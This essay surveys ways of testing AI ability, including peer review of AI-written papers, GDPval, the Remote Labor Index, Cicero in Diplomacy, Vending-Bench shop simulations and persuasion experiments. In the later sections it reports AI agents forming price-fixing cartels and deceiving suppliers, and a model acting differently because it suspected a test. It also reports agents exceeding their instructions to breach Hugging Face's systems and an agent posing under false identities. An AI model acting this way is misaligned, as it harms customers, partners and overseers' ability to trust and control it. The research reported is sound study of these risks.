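AI-written papers had already done better with other reviewers in 2025. The Japanese company Sakana submitted three manuscripts by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The reviewers did not know who had written them. One manuscript scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Later that year, the company Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main proceedings.

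Blind review of a machine's paper resembles a Turing test in which the paper is compared with the other submissions. Reviewers judge whether the paper is as good as papers by people, not whether a machine wrote it, and its quality is more relevant than whether it sounds human. Blind review is also a practical version of Barnett and Besiroglu's idea that a model can do research if nobody can tell its research papers from a person's.

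Acceptance showed that a system could take a project from an idea through experiments to a paper that experts judged publishable. Zochi's acceptance is weaker evidence of this, because people helped prepare the manuscript and took part in the rebuttal, the part of peer review most like an interrogation, in which authors answer reviewers' criticisms.

Passing peer review did not show that the findings were correct or important. NeurIPS, for example, asks reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line. Reviewers' decisions also depend partly on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Systems that cannot do good research may therefore pass often enough that, by Bayes' rule, a pass is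 only weak evidence of research ability.

An accepted paper is weaker evidence of a system's ability when the system has submitted many. If each paper by a weak system had a 20% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 49% with three submissions and 99% with twenty. Sakana's three submissions are on record, but another developer could submit dozens and announce only the successes.

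The judges explain the contrast with the two rejections in 2026 better than the models do, since Claude Opus 4.8 was newer than anything available to Sakana. A conference reviewer spends a few hours on a paper and may not know its subject well, while the judges in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment were authors who had worked on the same question for months. Turing tests have the same weakness as conference review when the interrogators are students making small talk.

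### What an interrogator could find out

A good interrogator could learn a lot about a witness's research ability in two hours by asking it to explain a method, find the flaw in an experiment or plan a study. Current models do these things well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which expert judges rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models.

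The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested would probably have impressed an interrogator too. They understood the questions, suggested sensible approaches and could obtain accurate criticism of their own drafts. They might well have told the interrogator that they would start again with better data if the first experiment failed, and only the six-day run showed that they would instead add a caveat and carry on.

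Choosing a problem is even harder to test in conversation. A witness can list ten promising questions and give reasons for each, but researchers may need months to find out which ones are productive. Two leading contributors to the training program in METR's experiment said they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. People still choose most of the problems at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies' figures are weak evidence of how well AI would choose them.

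Conversation matters to current automated research because agents take instructions from people and report back to them. They need to understand vague requests and describe failed experiments honestly. They do not need to pass as human, and feigning ignorance to do so would make them worse at the job.

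## Can AI hold a job? From Nilsson's employment test to measured work

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, proposed judging machines by their ability to do all the jobs that people do for pay, including AI research. He called this the employment test and wanted it to replace the Turing test.

### A score over every job

Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the core of Nilsson's proposal, that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people do, including their jobs. Conversation is only one of those things. The score would be the fraction of jobs that machines can perform acceptably, so it could rise gradually, whereas the Turing test is pass or fail.

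Nilsson published a sample of 22 jobs, including computer programmer, paralegal, marriage counsellor, dishwasher and roofer's helper. He took them from an American list of more than 1,500, according to his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008). He expected some colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He answered by asking what they thought "human-level" meant, since humans do all of them.

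Nilsson later refined the rule to give machines credit for any job they were capable of doing, whether or not an employer had automated it, according to *What is AGI?* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. One reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the making of buggy whips did. The refined test resembles Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages, but it omits his requirement that the machines cost roughly as much as human workers. A machine that could do every job, but only at a hundred times the human wage, would therefore get full credit even though it would change very little.

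The score also depends on how jobs are weighted. If every job title counts equally, automating geographers raises the score as much as automating retail salespeople, who are far more numerous. Weighting by wages or employment would avoid this.

An employment test also needs a way to judge whether a machine can do a job acceptably. MIRI suggested a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. It admitted that this was a little unfair, because probably no single person could pass a long list of such exams, although many gifted people could pass nearly any one of them with enough training. A more serious problem is that human tests can give misleading results when used to measure AI, as Ernest Davis, who helped develop the Winograd schemas, warns in a chapter published by the OECD. An examiner who watches a candidate park a lorry assumes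 many abilities that the exam never checks, such as recognizing a child's ball in the road as a warning. Those assumptions are usually safe for a person but may be wrong for a machine.

### Machines that can learn a job

Nilsson called for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than 1,500 separate programs. Such a system would start with minimal, although extensive, built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) quote his call in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* and adopt it as a practical goal for AGI research.

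In his history of AI, Nilsson (2010) connected the idea to Turing, who had suggested in 1950 that it might be easier to build a program like a child's mind and educate it than to build an adult mind. Nilsson called such systems "habile" if they could learn to use specialized software tools as people do. In 1996 he had also set a challenge for an office robot that runs errands. The robot would have to work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming, and learn tasks its programmers had not foreseen.

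Hayes and Ford remarked that there are already plenty of people, but Nilsson replied that employers would always want machines that cost less than the people they now pay.

A fair employment test needs some jobs that the developers did not know about in advance, because the fraction of jobs automated does not show whether a system can be taught. A thousand narrow programs and one good learner might both score 60% on today's list, but only the learner would have much chance with a job invented next year.

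### Would you keep the hire?

Employers usually assess people by interview, but according to *Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay from GPT-4's first year, this would not work for AI. Interview questions have to make sense to a stranger, so they need little context, and language models do best on such questions. An interviewer cannot usefully ask how the company should change its product plan after a competitor's announcement yesterday, because the answer depends on knowledge of the company that takes months to acquire. The essay recommends giving the AI a trial project instead and comparing it with people who do the job for a living, who are usually better at it than the average person.

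Later proposals follow this advice. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million by selling things online. This tests whether the AI can run a business, without comparing it to a human. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an "economic Turing test", in which an employer hires an agent for a trial period and decides whether to keep it before learning that it is a machine.

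Ng (2026) proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback throughout. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

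Mann and Ng both keep Turing's comparison with a human but apply it to work instead of conversation. Ng also lets the judge choose the tasks, as Turing's interrogator chose the questions, so developers cannot tune their models to the work in advance. The training period in Ng's test adds Nilsson's requirement that the machine be able to learn. A machine gains nothing in Ng's test by pretending to be bad at arithmetic, as it could in Turing's game.

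The drawback is that a claim of general ability would need many trials, each lasting several days and requiring a skilled human for comparison, because a machine that passed as a call-centre operator might fail as a paralegal. Ng would welcome a competition in which every system failed, because he thinks exaggerated claims about AGI mislead students choosing careers and executives choosing investments.

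### GDPval: experts compare finished work

Two groups published large measurements of paid work in October 2025. One was OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark named after gross domestic product. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, then chose the occupations in each sector with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

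Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. OpenAI published 220 tasks, five for each occupation, and used them to compare models. The professionals reported that these 220 tasks took a median of five hours. Such estimates are uncertain, since *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for GDPval.

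Experts in the same occupation ranked the deliverables without being told who or what had made them. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average. The grading was not perfectly blind, because some models had recognizable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two human experts agreed only 71% of the time, so some verdicts must have been matters of taste.

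Experts rated 47.6% of the deliverables from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as the professional's or better. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%, and the older GPT-4o 12.5%. Claude was strongest on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy. All the models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

Those are launch scores for models that their developers have since replaced several times, so they say little about what AI can do now. The relation between score and savings should last longer. GPT-5 produced a deliverable about 90 times as fast as a professional, but somebody still has to check it. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the average time if a professional reviews the model's attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt is not good enough:

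T = M + R + (1 − w)H

- M is the model's working time, about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5.
- R is the time to review the result, 109 minutes.
- w is the model's win rate, 0.39.
- H is the time a professional needs to do the task alone, 404 minutes.

The total is 360 minutes, so the professional finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. For GPT-4o, the total is 464 minutes, which is longer than the task takes without the model. A model as quick as GPT-5 must win at least 28% of the time to save any time, because the review alone takes more than a quarter as long as the task.

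The formula leaves out the cost of serious errors. When other experts examined a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often called them acceptable but worse than the human's. They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic, a category that covers wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. With a win rate of 39%, catastrophic deliverables make up nearly 2% of the total. By the method above, GPT-5 saved about $54 a task. If every catastrophic deliverable reached a customer, an average loss of about $3,000 from each would cancel the savings. If reviewers caught nine in ten, the average loss from each one they missed would have to be about $30,000. Professionals make expensive mistakes too, but Patwardhan and colleagues did not estimate how often.

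*Joules-to-GDP* describes GDPWorks, which will add 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, such as environmental scientist and purchasing manager. The median task takes an expert four hours and comes with six reference files, compared with one file for the median GDPval task.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built a test from work that people had already sold. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. They include video production, architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few cost over $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 private so that developers cannot train AI on them.

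An agent receives the same written brief and input files as the freelancer. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Agent | Automation rate at launch | Total price of the projects it completed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
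| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 |

Manus, the best agent, completed about six projects out of 240. Together they were priced at about 1.2% of the $143,991 total for the whole set, so they were cheaper than average. The differences between agents are one or two projects each and may be luck. Evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables to detect progress that fell short of a finished project. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

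The failures were often obvious. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next, or a floor plan did not match the client's sketch. The successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

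Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because almost every deliverable failed. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time. But Mazeika and colleagues also audited every deliverable the evaluators passed, and evaluators are unlikely to disagree about an eight-second video.

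### Why the same model scored 39% and 1.7%

GPT-5 took both tests within a few months of its release, so a difference between models cannot explain the gap.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | One request from a professional's job | A whole freelance project |
| Number of items | 220 | 240 |
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Time per evaluation | Over an hour | 11 minutes |
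| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |

The projects' greater length explains only part of the gap. If an 11.5-hour project consisted of 2.3 five-hour pieces, and GPT-5 had a 39% chance of getting each one right, it would complete about 11% of such projects (0.39 to the power 2.3), far more than the 1.7% it actually completed.

The kind of work probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, which suit language models. Freelance work includes much more design, animation and audio, and agents have to produce file types that few office workers use. Agents already had trouble with files on GDPval, where more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made contained stray black squares until OpenAI added instructions to the prompt.

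Agents were also bad at checking their own work. When the same instructions told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them, the share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. An agent can check a slide at a glance, but checking a video game requires playing it, and checking a building design requires comparing several views. One undetected fault, such as a corrupt file, can also make a whole project unusable to the client.

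Task specification explains less of the difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index than one might expect. GDPval's requests are unusually complete, and graders called 89% of them well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, omitting details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. But the Remote Labor Index also supplies a sufficient brief and all the necessary files. Neither test includes a client who changes their mind or a colleague who has the missing figures, so in the context they provide, both tests differ more from ordinary employment than from each other.

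A stricter standard does not explain the gap either. GDPval counts a usable deliverable as a loss if the professional's was better. Adding the losing deliverables that experts considered acceptable or even better than the human's brings the share of GPT-5's work that was fit for use to about 80%, which widens the gap.

Together, the two tests suggest that in 2025 AI could produce many of the documents office workers produce, but could rarely complete a whole multimedia project. Neither score is the fraction Nilsson wanted. The 44 occupations are a small part of the 831 for which Patwardhan and colleagues had wage data, and five tasks are a small sample of any occupation. Both tests also leave out physical work, although at least nine of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample are mainly physical.

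### Nine tasks out of ten

A job is more than a list of tasks, so a system can do most of the tasks well and still be unable to replace the worker. For example, a paralegal, one of the jobs on Nilsson's list, might do 100 tasks in a 40-hour week. Ninety are routine, such as summarizing documents, filling in forms and drafting letters, and take 20 minutes each, or 30 hours in all. The other ten take an hour each and include persuading a nervous client to hand over a bank statement, and noticing that two cases need the same expert witness on the same morning. An AI system might do all the routine tasks well but none of the other ten.

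Even if the firm knows which ten tasks the system will get wrong, it still needs somebody for ten hours a week. That person must also know the cases well enough to notice the clash of dates, and the paralegal used to gain that knowledge by doing the routine work.

If the firm does not know which ten will go wrong, somebody has to check all 100. If checking takes 27% as long as doing the work, as in GDPval, it takes 11 hours, and redoing the failures takes another ten. The firm still needs a person for 21 hours a week, a little over half the original job, even though the system does 90% of the tasks well.

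The tasks also depend on one another. If each case involved ten tasks and 10% of tasks failed at random, only 35% of cases (0.9 to the tenth power) would be free of errors. A missed court deadline in one of the remaining cases could cost the firm more than a year of the paralegal's wages.

But the system could still put people out of work. A firm with two paralegals might keep one, who would check the system's output and do the difficult tasks that both used to do. The system would score nothing for this occupation on Nilsson's scale because it cannot do the whole job, even though it would have replaced almost half of the working hours. The share of jobs that machines can do and the share of work they can take over may therefore rise at very different times.

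### Trust, liability and work that does not exist yet

One objection to the employment test is that employers pay for more than output. They also want someone to take responsibility for mistakes, and the law may require a licensed person to sign a prescription or a contract. *Beyond the Turing Test* lists such rules, along with slow adaptation and distrust of AI's unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses, as reasons people may keep jobs that a machine could do. Nilsson's refinement avoids this objection by testing capability regardless of what employers do. That is reasonable for a definition of human-level AI, but a forecaster could not use a high score to predict when employment will change.

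People could keep working even if machines were better at everything. Foresight Institute points to comparative advantage. If there are not enough machines to do all the work, employers gain most by using them where their lead is largest and hiring people for the rest. The number of people in work is therefore a poor measure of what machines can do. That number can also fall when machines are worse than people but much cheaper.

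Jobs also change as machines take over parts of them. Nilsson quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who compared automation to a rising sea that covers the tasks machines do best and leaves people to work on the remaining land. When the submerged tasks are done better, the remaining human tasks become more valuable, and Nilsson adds that automation may also raise new peaks for people to work on. A list of jobs from 2005 therefore describes human work less accurately every year, and a machine that mastered the whole list might be able to do many jobs that nobody does any more.

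Mazeika and colleagues argue that this matters less for AI than for earlier inventions. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it could not do the jobs they moved to next. An AI that could do all current remote work without overfitting, that is, without having merely learned the test projects, would probably have the general abilities to learn new jobs as they appeared. This argument repeats Nilsson's case for teachable machines and depends on the same condition. Keeping the test projects private makes overfitting harder, but testing directly whether a system learns requires giving it a job that is new to it.

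A list of existing jobs also leaves out work that no person could do, such as writing hundreds of mathematical papers in a few weeks. A system with that ability might change a whole field of science but still fail as a receptionist and score badly on Nilsson's test. A high score on the test would be strong evidence that AI could transform the economy, but a low score would not rule that out.

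## Strategic skill: Diplomacy, running a shop and real-world incidents

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test work that nobody is trying to obstruct. In business and politics, the result of a decision also depends on rivals, allies and suppliers who have their own plans. Strategic skill is the ability to choose well in such situations, often over a long time. People bargain, promise and threaten in words, so conversation might reveal this skill. The board game Diplomacy can test whether it does, because players need to negotiate well as well as choose good moves.

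### Cicero's two parts

In Diplomacy, seven players represent European powers just before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. A player who controls more than half of them wins. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, and then everyone submits orders at the same time. An attack usually needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. Players therefore need allies, but the promises they make to each other are not binding.

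Meta's Cicero was the first AI system to reach human level in the full game, according to Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Its dialogue model was a fairly small language model that Meta trained further on nearly 13 million messages from online games. Such a model can imitate Diplomacy players' messages without having any plan. Meta therefore built a separate planning engine to steer it, as follows:

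1. The engine predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chooses orders for Cicero. For the player Cicero is about to address, it picks whichever of that player's likely orders would help Cicero most. Together these orders are the "intent" of the message.
3. The dialogue model writes a message to match the intent. If Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, it might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?"
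4. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or reveal too much to an enemy.
5. The engine recalculates whenever Cicero sends or receives a message.

Experts examined messages written for 126 game situations. The dialogue model's messages agreed with Cicero's plan 76% of the time when the model had access to neither the board nor the intent, and 93% of the time when it had access to both.

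The engine's hardest job was predicting people. An earlier program that had learned only by playing against itself did badly in games with several humans, because its habits did not match what human allies expected. Cicero's engine assumes instead that each player wants a good result but also plays roughly as people usually do. It predicts that a player will choose the probabilities π that maximise

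u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

- u is the player's expected score, given what the others are likely to do.
- τ is how often people make each move in that position after that conversation.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from τ.
- λ sets how strongly human habit counts against the expected score.

Suppose people in a certain position attack 20% of the time, and attacking would raise the player's expected share of the points by 0.1. If the other players' moves stay fixed, the formula gives a probability of attacking of 22% when λ is 1, 40% when it is 0.1 and almost 100% when it is 0.01.

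Conversation affects the plan through τ. In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, the engine predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and Cicero pulls back its own fleet. If England replies with hostility, the engine predicts an attack, and Cicero attacks first. If England agrees only on condition that Cicero leave two territories undefended, Cicero moves the fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

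### Forty games against unsuspecting people

Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. An equal split among seven players would give each 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

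No message during the games suggested that a player thought Cicero was an AI. One person said after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but nobody followed this up. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Cicero passed as a human player. However, nobody had told the players that a particular game included an AI, and they were busy trying to win. Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players missed these mistakes because hurried people make similar ones. The games therefore show that Cicero aroused little suspicion, which is easier than passing as human when questioned by an interrogator.

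### Did Cicero win by talking?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the effect of Cicero's messages from the effect of its moves. They first ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers and three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, those three wrote normally, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. The best form of communication was worth about 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, a difference that could easily be chance, while playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 more.

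Cicero then played 24 games with people, who filled two to four of the seven seats in each game while copies of Cicero took the rest. Cicero won 20 games, but that overstates its advantage, because it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. The supply centre counts are clearer evidence of its skill. On average, Cicero finished with more centres than the human players did in all seven positions, for example 7.9 as Austria against their 1.0.

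To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players to enter their planned orders before negotiating. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient had not planned the move but then made it. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, and Cicero in 10.9%. People also suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. Yet by an automatic count, Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did, though only about half of the broken commitments flagged were real.

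So Cicero was a better player than its opponents but a worse persuader, and most of its success probably came from the planning engine. The experiments never tested a silent Cicero against people, who might have ganged up on a player who ignored them, so they do not show that talk was useless.

This time the players knew they might face a bot. Wongkamjan and colleagues rated the players' guesses with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bots found with the share of accusations that were right. The score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people could reliably identify Cicero. I would be less certain if the score treats bots as the target.

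Cicero held about four of the six other seats in a typical game, so a player who called every opponent a bot would also have scored about 0.8.

Later work has replaced Cicero's special design with general language models. The test software in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) lets ordinary models play the full game, including negotiation, without Diplomacy training. Larger models did best, but a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a game. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested GPT-4o and o1, among others, and switched negotiation off to check whether they could play at all. *DipLLM* (2025) trained a language model to play Diplomacy without negotiation. It won 22.3% of games against programs that included a version of Cicero without its usual search. Equally matched players would each win at most one game in seven. These models are now old, and playing against programs does not show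 whether a model can win over human allies.

### From an emailed FBI complaint to $15,000

A game of Diplomacy lasts a few hours, but running a business requires sensible decisions for months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests this with a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and has to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and restock the machine. Each step is easy, but a run can last 2,000 messages.

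Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its results varied greatly, and in its worst run it sold nothing. It wrongly assumed an order had arrived, failed to restock and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up, so forgetting does not seem to explain them.

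Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shopkeeper, "Claudius", lost money and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic also reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, so conversation was a weakness in this setting.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and tools made the shop profitable in a second phase, but that people could still manipulate it and it ran into legal problems. A kiosk at the Wall Street Journal did much worse in December 2025, even with a second agent acting as chief executive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent running it bought a PlayStation 5, wine and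 a live fish, and that the kiosk ended in financial ruin.

Andon Labs, the company behind these tests, added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds to the simulation. *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model $500 and a simulated year, and scores it on its final bank balance. The table combines figures from the leaderboard, Futurism and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

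| Model | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | just over $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

Progress has not been steady. Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5, though the gap is smaller than the leaderboard's margin of error for Opus 5. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings. The model suspected it was being tested and recalled details from the original Vending-Bench paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and haggled weakly. Its suspicion was partly correct, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers.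 But its low score may be weak evidence of how it would run a shop it believed to be real.

A high balance does not show that a model traded honestly. Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel when it competed with other models' machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a later contest GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Andon Labs found no collusion among the three models it tested in September 2026, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark with machines at several sites, adds that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

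### More persuasive and less humanlike

Cicero persuaded people about half as often as other humans did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found in four experiments with 6,923 people that newer models are far better at persuasion. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid for research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much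 further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not significantly improve their results. The coached debaters' disadvantage disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to about 92 seconds a reply and cut its messages from 294 words to about 55. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

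Slowing the AI down made it seem more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, but less persuasive. This shows that the AI's advantage did not depend on passing as human. It does not show that seeming human makes a speaker less convincing, because the slowdown caused both changes. A model hiding its identity would probably have to slow down, but it could still argue about as well as a coached champion.

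In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and may be easier to reach than voters, who can close the window.

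People could hardly tell when their partner was making things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. That makes persuasive AI dangerous even when it is clearly labelled as AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, though a label might matter more in a long conversation.

### When passing as human adds to the danger

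Other harms depend on the target believing that a person is writing. In a test by AISI, an agent used false identities to pressure a person. Invented colleagues or supporters have influence only while the target thinks they are real, so skill at posing as human increases this danger. A single system can also maintain more identities than one human fraudster could.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. They did not need to pass as human to do it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation scored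 them.

The agents used language to coordinate with one another, so they would have been just as dangerous if any human reader had recognized their messages as a machine's. The danger came from their technical skill, their ability to divide up work and their willingness to exceed their instructions, none of which a Turing test measures.

### Which strategic skills show in conversation

An interrogator can test some strategic skills directly. They could describe a Diplomacy position, ask for the best orders and compare the answer with an expert's. Persuasion can also be tested if many interrogators record their opinions before and after the conversation, since one person might change their mind for other reasons. An interrogator could also play a customer and press for a discount, which would have exposed Claudius's main weakness.

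But refusing one bad deal is much easier than refusing them for a month. Almost any current model would answer no if asked whether a shop should sell a metal cube for less than it paid. Only sales records can show whether the model still follows that policy after twenty customers have appealed for sympathy. An interrogator can get a model to agree to a minimum price, but can't check the prices it later charges.

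Honesty is particularly hard to establish by asking, since a deceptive agent can give the same answer as an honest one. Observing the agent at work is better, but Fable 5.2's suspicions show that an agent may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. An interrogator with a single machine witness cannot study coordination, so researchers have to run many agents together and read what they write to one another.

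## Physical skill and the coffee test

An AI system can negotiate, run a simulated shop or break into a company's network without a body. Some researchers think a test of human-level AI should also require one, and the best known of their tests involves making coffee.

### Tests that require a body

In 2007 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar home. As MIRI recounts, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleagues turned this into a test for AGI. The robot must enter an average American house, find the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in the cabinet. According to Assembly Magazine, Wozniak has also challenged inventors to build a robot that can brew a perfect cup in his house.

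A chatbot can explain every step of making coffee, but a robot taking the coffee test also has to open the right cupboard, notice that the water tank is empty and stop pouring before the mug overflows.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had a more theoretical reason for requiring a body. Around 1990 he proposed the Total Turing Test, in which a robot must be indistinguishable from a person in conversation and in everything people do with objects and with one another. He compared a program that handles only words to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads to more symbols the learner does not understand. In his view, words get their meaning from the ability to recognize and handle the things they name. He suspected that no machine without this ability could pass as human through a lifetime of exchanging letters. Passing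 a fifteen-minute test does not refute that, but language models have got further without bodies than his comparison suggests they would.

Goertzel also suggested a robot student that enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. MIRI thought this was probably harder than making coffee. That ranking now looks doubtful, because much of a degree consists of reading and writing, which language models do well. The Metaculus question on general AI sets a narrower physical task, assembling a model Ferrari. It requires only one successful demonstration, so an unreliable robot could pass by trying many times.

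The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (2018) that "stupid chat bots" had done well at Turing's test. He proposed a test of much broader competence, in which a robot looks after an old man at home for ten or twenty years. The robot would have to lift his frail, unsteady body out of bed and judge when to make him do things for himself. If it noticed that his pyjamas were wet and he asked it not to tell his children, it would have to decide whether to keep the secret.

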